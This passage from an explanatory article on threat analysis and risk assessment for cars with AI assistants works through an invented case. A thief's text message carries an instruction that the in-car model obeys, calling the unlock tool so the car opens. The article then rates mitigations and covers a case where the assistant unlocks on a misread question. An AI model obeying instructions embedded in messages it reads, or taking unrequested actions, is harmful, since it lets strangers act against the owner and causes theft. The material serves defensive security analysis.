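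One proposal is to sort each new finding by whether the analysis already covers it. If a newly discovered weakness lies on a known attack path, the team updates that path's feasibility. If no known path uses the weakness, the team has overlooked a threat and adds it. An incident that matches a known damage scenario may change that scenario's impact rating. Otherwise, the team adds a new damage scenario.

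Suppose an owner reports that her agent ran the engine for an hour in the garage. If the analysis lists only wasted fuel as a consequence of repeated starts, the analyst has to add carbon monoxide poisoning.

Grimm and colleagues also want a separate process for incidents. Under the standard, a company starts handling an incident only from within its vulnerability process. This works badly for agents, which can cause an incident without anyone exploiting a flaw.

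### When the supplier changes the model without notice

A carmaker can reopen the analysis for a new model version only if it knows the version has changed, and with a rented model it may not know. The best protection is a contract that keeps the version fixed and requires notice before a change, but a small customer may not get one.

Without such a contract, the carmaker can send the model the same set of attacks every night and watch the results, but these can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model normally follows 0.2 per cent of the attacks and an update raises this to 2 per cent. If the runs are independent, the carmaker needs 149 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure after the update. But the old model would also fail at least once in 149 runs on about 26 per cent of nights.

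If the alarm requires two failures in 150 runs, false alarms fall to about 4 per cent of nights. The test still detects the change on about 80 per cent of nights, so two or three nights would usually be enough. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent, would take far more runs.

The nightly test also uses a fixed set of attacks, a weakness that *The Attacker Moves Second* criticises in published evaluations. A model might resist all of these attacks and still be easier to attack in a new way. The test can show that something has changed, but a good result doesn't prove that the model is as safe as before.

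CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for when an operator should return to a system without AI. For the car, two failures in one night could switch off the unlock tool until an engineer has looked at the results, while the agent keeps answering questions.

Limits outside the model make an unannounced change to the model less serious. If the unlock service accepts only requests to open the boot during a delivery slot, that limit applies whichever model the provider runs. A carmaker that rents its model should therefore rely on such limits, not on the behaviour of one version, when it decides to retain a risk.

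### Keeping several companies' analyses together

A carmaker rarely analyses a whole vehicle alone. Suppliers assess their own components, often with different methods, and treat the results as confidential. Grimm and colleagues propose a permanent management process that tracks all these analyses, from the vehicle down to its smallest components, and controls who may see which parts. The cybersecurity interface agreement between customer and supplier would specify what information they share and which rating method they use, and it would remain in force after development ends.

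With such a record, an engineer who finds a flaw in a small component can trace its effects upwards to the vehicle. The paper sets out the process but doesn't test it in a company.

*An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers* (Song, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange in more detail for software-defined vehicles, whose functions depend largely on software that the maker can update. The supplier and the carmaker do the analysis together twice, first on the early concept and again during development, when they know the actual chips and software. In the second round, the supplier uses vulnerability databases and penetration tests to look for new attack paths.

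The carmaker also revises the supplier's impact ratings, because a supplier doesn't know what the rest of the vehicle will do. The carmaker takes the logarithm of the supplier's rating, applies a coefficient for the type of vehicle, the number of backup systems and the rules in the target market, and converts the result back to one of the four levels.

Song and colleagues tried this on the control unit for the rear of a virtual electric car. The supplier's analysis rated unintended acceleration as severe, but the carmaker lowered the rating to major because a central computer could detect and limit the acceleration. The carmaker raised the rating for a failed software update from negligible to major.

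The formula makes the re-rating consistent but not necessarily correct, since each company sets the coefficients itself. Song and colleagues report that experts judged the method favourably, but they didn't try it on a production vehicle.

Re-rating is especially important for a language model, because its supplier may regard a wrong answer as a minor defect. The same answer can unlock the car once the carmaker connects an unlock tool. The coefficient for backup systems also needs care, because one hostile text may cause errors in both the main system and the backup if they run the same model.

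If the analysis of one system passes a risk to another, Song and colleagues also have the carmaker check that the second analysis has a matching entry, so that nobody drops the shared risk. For a rented general-purpose model, there may be no second analysis, because the provider has never assessed what its model could do in a car. The carmaker then has to write that analysis itself and mark the provider's behaviour as an assumption.

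## How does the assessment of one car change when an assistant is added?

In this invented example, a software update raises the risk value of a car theft from 2 to 4, even though the lock stays the same. The owner is an electrician who keeps her tools in the car and has her phone number painted on the door. She can unlock the car from anywhere with the carmaker's app. The app sends a request to the carmaker's server, which signs an unlock command and sends it to the car over the mobile network.

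The asset is the remote unlock function, and the property to protect is its authorised scope, meaning the car should open only when the owner wants it to. In the damage scenario, a thief opens the parked car and takes the tools. The analyst rates the financial impact as major, one level above the theft in the earlier door-lock example, because the tools cost several thousand euros and the owner loses income until she replaces them.

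The ratings below use the standard's example points, bands and risk matrix:

| | Forged command, before the update | Hostile message, after the update | Hostile message, unlock tool removed | Hostile message to the owner's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 day: 0 | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 1 day: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
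| Knowledge of the item | confidential: 7 | restricted: 3 | confidential: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | specialized: 4 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Sum | 22 | 6 | 17 | 3 |
| Attack feasibility | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Risk value at major impact | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

### Before the update

Without an assistant, the thief has to forge a signed command. The analyst takes the definition of each level from EVITA, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it. An expert is someone who knows security algorithms, hardware and attack techniques, and the thief needs all of that knowledge to find a flaw in the signing (6 points). He also needs up to a month (4 points) and the carmaker's internal design documents (7 points).

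Reaching the car is easy (1), because the attacker needs less than a day near it while it is parked on the street. The radio equipment he needs is specialized (4), because he doesn't already own it but can buy it without much trouble.

The sum is 22, so the feasibility is low and the risk value is 2. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or higher. The carmaker in the example follows that practice and retains the risk. Its cybersecurity claim rests on the assumption that a thief can't open the car without confidential design data.

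### After the update

The update adds an assistant that reads the owner's messages aloud and can unlock the doors. The thief no longer has to forge anything:

1. He copies the phone number from the car door.
2. He sends a text message that asks for a quote and also contains an instruction to unlock the car.
3. The owner, who is working in a customer's house, asks the assistant to read her new messages.
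4. The model follows the instruction and calls the unlock tool.
5. The server signs a genuine command, the car opens, and the thief takes the tools.

The attacker can write the message and try it on a hired car within a day (0 points). He has to be proficient (3), which in EVITA means familiar with how the system behaves. The analyst assumes that the attacker also needs the names of the assistant's tools, which the carmaker shares only with partner companies, so this knowledge is restricted (3). He can send a message at any time (0) and needs only a phone (0).

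The sum is 6, the feasibility is high and the risk value is 4. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) gives the same value for a threat with major safety impact and high feasibility.

Two of these ratings are open to dispute, but the feasibility is high either way. The thief has to be near the car when it opens, so another analyst might rate the window of opportunity as easy and get 7. By Breier and Hou's stricter rule, the tool names might count as public, which would give 3. The team records separately how often the model follows such a message.

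The forged command still works after the update and still scores 22. Both attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, in which the car opens without the owner's authorisation, so the easier path sets the rating. The claim from the first assessment is now wrong, because a thief can open the car without confidential design data.

### With the unlock tool removed

The carmaker now changes the software to remove the assistant's unlock tool whenever outside content is in the context. When the owner asks to hear her messages, the thief's text enters the context and the software removes the tool. To succeed, he has to get text into the context without the software recognising it as outside content. He might try a contact name copied from her phone, or a note in the assistant's memory that has lost its label.

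The analyst re-rates the path for this harder attack:

- Elapsed time is up to a month (4), because the thief has to search for a gap and test each candidate.
- He has to be an expert (6), because he must understand both the model and the software that labels the text.
- Knowledge is confidential (7), because the labelling software runs on the carmaker's server and nobody can extract it from a purchased car.
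- The window is still unlimited (0) and the equipment is still standard (0), because he can send messages at any time from an ordinary phone.

The sum is 17, which gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 3.

The 4 points for elapsed time are based on judgment. The carmaker can check who has access to the labelling software, but nobody has timed a search for a gap in it. The carmaker could test the estimate by hiring experts for a month and giving them the confidential documents. If they find a gap after two weeks, the score stays at 4. If they find nothing, the analyst has some reason to choose "up to 6 months" (17 points), which raises the sum to 30 and lowers the feasibility to very low. But one unsuccessful team is weak evidence, because another attacker may think of something the team didn't.

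Until such results exist, the risk value should stay at 4, following Breier and Hou's rule on untested resistance.

Even at 17 points, the hostile message takes the same time, expertise and knowledge as the forged command, with simpler equipment and a wider window of opportunity. Improving the signatures on unlock commands would not lower the risk value, because the hostile message would remain the easier attack.

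Under its own practice, the carmaker must still treat a risk with a value of 3. It could add a rule in the car that accepts an unlock command from the assistant only when the owner's phone is within a few metres. The owner could still use the assistant to open the car when her hands are full. The thief would have to empty the car while she stood next to it, so the window of opportunity would become difficult (10 points) and the sum would rise to 27, which is very low feasibility. The risk value for the theft would then be 2, because the forged command would still be possible, and more work on the assistant couldn't lower it further.

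### How far two ratings move the result

Elapsed time and knowledge of the item are the best ratings to vary, because the analyst had to estimate the time and because the value of secrecy depends on how well the carmaker keeps it. The table shows the sum and the risk value for each path when one of these ratings moves by one level:

| Path | As rated | Less time | More time | Less secret knowledge | More secret knowledge |
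|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged command | 22: 2 | 19: 3 | 35: 1 | 18: 3 | 26: 1 |
| Hostile message | 6: 4 | already at the lowest level | 7: 4 | 3: 4 | 10: 4 |
| Hostile message, unlock tool removed | 17: 3 | 14: 3 | 30: 1 | 13: 4 | 21: 2 |

The value of 4 after the update is the most reliable result. It stays the same even if the analyst raises both ratings by one level, because the sum is then only 11. The carmaker therefore has to act on the hostile message whichever of these ratings its experts prefer.

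The result with the tool removed is much less certain, because changing one rating by one level can produce any risk value from 1 to 4 for this path. If a former employee published the labelling software's design for partner companies to read, the knowledge rating would drop to restricted, the sum would be 13, and the control would no longer lower the risk value. Where the table shows 1, the risk value for the theft as a whole would still be 2 because of the forged command.

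The scale itself causes part of this. Going from "up to 1 month" to "up to 6 months" adds 13 points, but the medium and low bands together are only 11 points wide. This change therefore always moves an attack from medium feasibility to very low, skipping low. With EVITA's 10 points for up to six months, the sum would be 23 instead of 30 and the feasibility would be low.

The risk value before the update is also sensitive to the estimated time needed to forge the command. If forging it took a week instead of a month, the sum would be 19 and the risk value would be 3, so the carmaker would have had to treat the risk before adding an assistant. The update would then raise the risk value by one level instead of two.

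Rating the financial impact as moderate would change the three values from 2, 4 and 3 to 2, 3 and 2. The carmaker would still have to act after the update, but removing the tool would be enough.

The attack-vector approach could hide the update's effect because it gives any path over a network a high feasibility rating. The forged command arrives over the mobile network, so the risk value would be 4 both before and after the update. An analyst could therefore conclude that the assistant made no difference to the theft, even though the thief now needs a text message instead of a month's work by an expert.

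### When the owner connects her own agent

Suppose the carmaker has removed the unlock tool as described, but the owner wants an agent that also handles her invoices. She installs one on her computer and gives it the login to her car account. The agent reads her messages and can unlock the car through the account. The carmaker's software doesn't assemble this agent's context, so it can't take the tool away when a stranger's message arrives.

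The thief sends the same message as before. If the agent is open source, he can look up how it works and test his message on his own copy, so even the 3 points for restricted knowledge no longer apply. The sum is 3 and the risk value is 4 again.

This value may never appear in the carmaker's assessment, because the agent is outside the vehicle and the standard therefore doesn't cover it. The file for the unlock function can correctly list a risk value of 3 for the carmaker's own assistant, even though the value for this owner's car is 4.

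The carmaker can still record the path without knowing which agent she chose. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) applies TARA to the network of a car factory whose suppliers need remote access. The carmaker can't control the suppliers' networks, so the analysis leaves them outside the item and treats each supplier's session as a connection from outside the boundary. The boundary has to provide the protection because some older machine controllers in the factory accept commands without authenticating the sender.

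The car is in a similar position, since it opens for any command the server has signed. The car's boundary is the point where requests reach the carmaker's server. The entry could read, "An outside program with a valid login requests an unlock that the owner did not want." The analyst can fill in every field for this entry by assuming that the program acts on hostile messages.

It makes sense to keep separate entries for cars with and without a connected agent. Breier and Hou distinguish between easier paths that a control within the item can remove and those it can't. If the carmaker can't or won't restrict the account, better labelling in its own assistant will lower the risk only for owners who haven't connected an agent.

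The carmaker could remove the path by closing the account to all outside software, but it may not be free to. UN Regulation No. 155 does not override other laws on authorised parties' access to a vehicle's data and functions. A carmaker subject to such a law would have to restrict what a connected program can do instead of excluding it.

The carmaker also can't count on a warning from the agent's maker. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026), a paper on software-defined vehicles, points out that the Cyber Resilience Act requires a third-party maker to report to the authorities and inform its users, but no rule requires that information to go directly to the carmaker. The carmaker may learn of an attack only when the authorities or the maker publish it.

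The carmaker can pass information to the agent's maker more easily than it can get information back. If the carmaker discovers that a message makes a popular agent unlock cars, it can report this to the national computer security incident response team, which can act as an intermediary. Under EU law anyone may make such a report, so this works even if the agent's maker doesn't answer the carmaker. The paper also proposes contract terms for sharing unpublished warnings and evidence of attacks, but the carmaker has no contract with the maker of an agent that the owner chose herself.

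### When the assistant misreads a request

Now suppose that nobody attacks. The owner, at lunch, asks the carmaker's assistant, "Is the car open?" The assistant mistakes the question for a request to unlock the car. The unlock tool is available because the context contains no outside content, so the assistant unlocks the car. Half an hour later, a passer-by notices that the car is unlocked and steals the tools inside.

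The loss is the same as before, but the analyst can't complete the form. The standard's headlamp example, as Marques and colleagues reproduce it, has eight entries:

| Entry | Hostile message | Misread question |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Remote unlock function | Remote unlock function |
| Cybersecurity property | Authorised scope | Authorised scope |
| Damage scenario | A thief empties the car | A passer-by finds the car open and empties it |
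| Threat scenario | The model takes a stranger's text for the owner's request | The model takes the owner's question for a request |
| Attack path | The thief sends a message and waits by the car | Cannot be filled in |
| Attack feasibility | High, from 6 points | Cannot be filled in |
| Impact | Financial, major | Financial, major |
| Risk value | 4 | Cannot be filled in |

The term "threat scenario" applies here only on a loose reading of its definition. The ISO/SAE definition includes the words "in order to realize a damage scenario", and the assistant did not act for that purpose.

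The passer-by's theft is not the missing attack path. An attack path consists of deliberate actions that bring about the threat scenario, and although he took the tools deliberately, the car was already open when he arrived. Without an attack path, the assessment also lacks a feasibility rating and a risk value, as in the garage case.

To rate the misreading, the analyst would need to know how often it happens. If 50,000 owners each ask about their doors once a day and the assistant misreads one question in 10,000, it opens five cars a day by mistake. The form has no field for the number of questions or the error rate. Since nobody is hurt, the carmaker would record the misreading as a weakness and rate the assistant as a threat source.

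The team can still decide what to do about the misreading because, according to Dantas and colleagues, the feasibility rating is an optional input to the treatment decision. The rule that the owner's phone must be within a few metres would have prevented this theft by keeping the car locked while she was at lunch. Removing the unlock tool after outside content arrives would not have prevented it.
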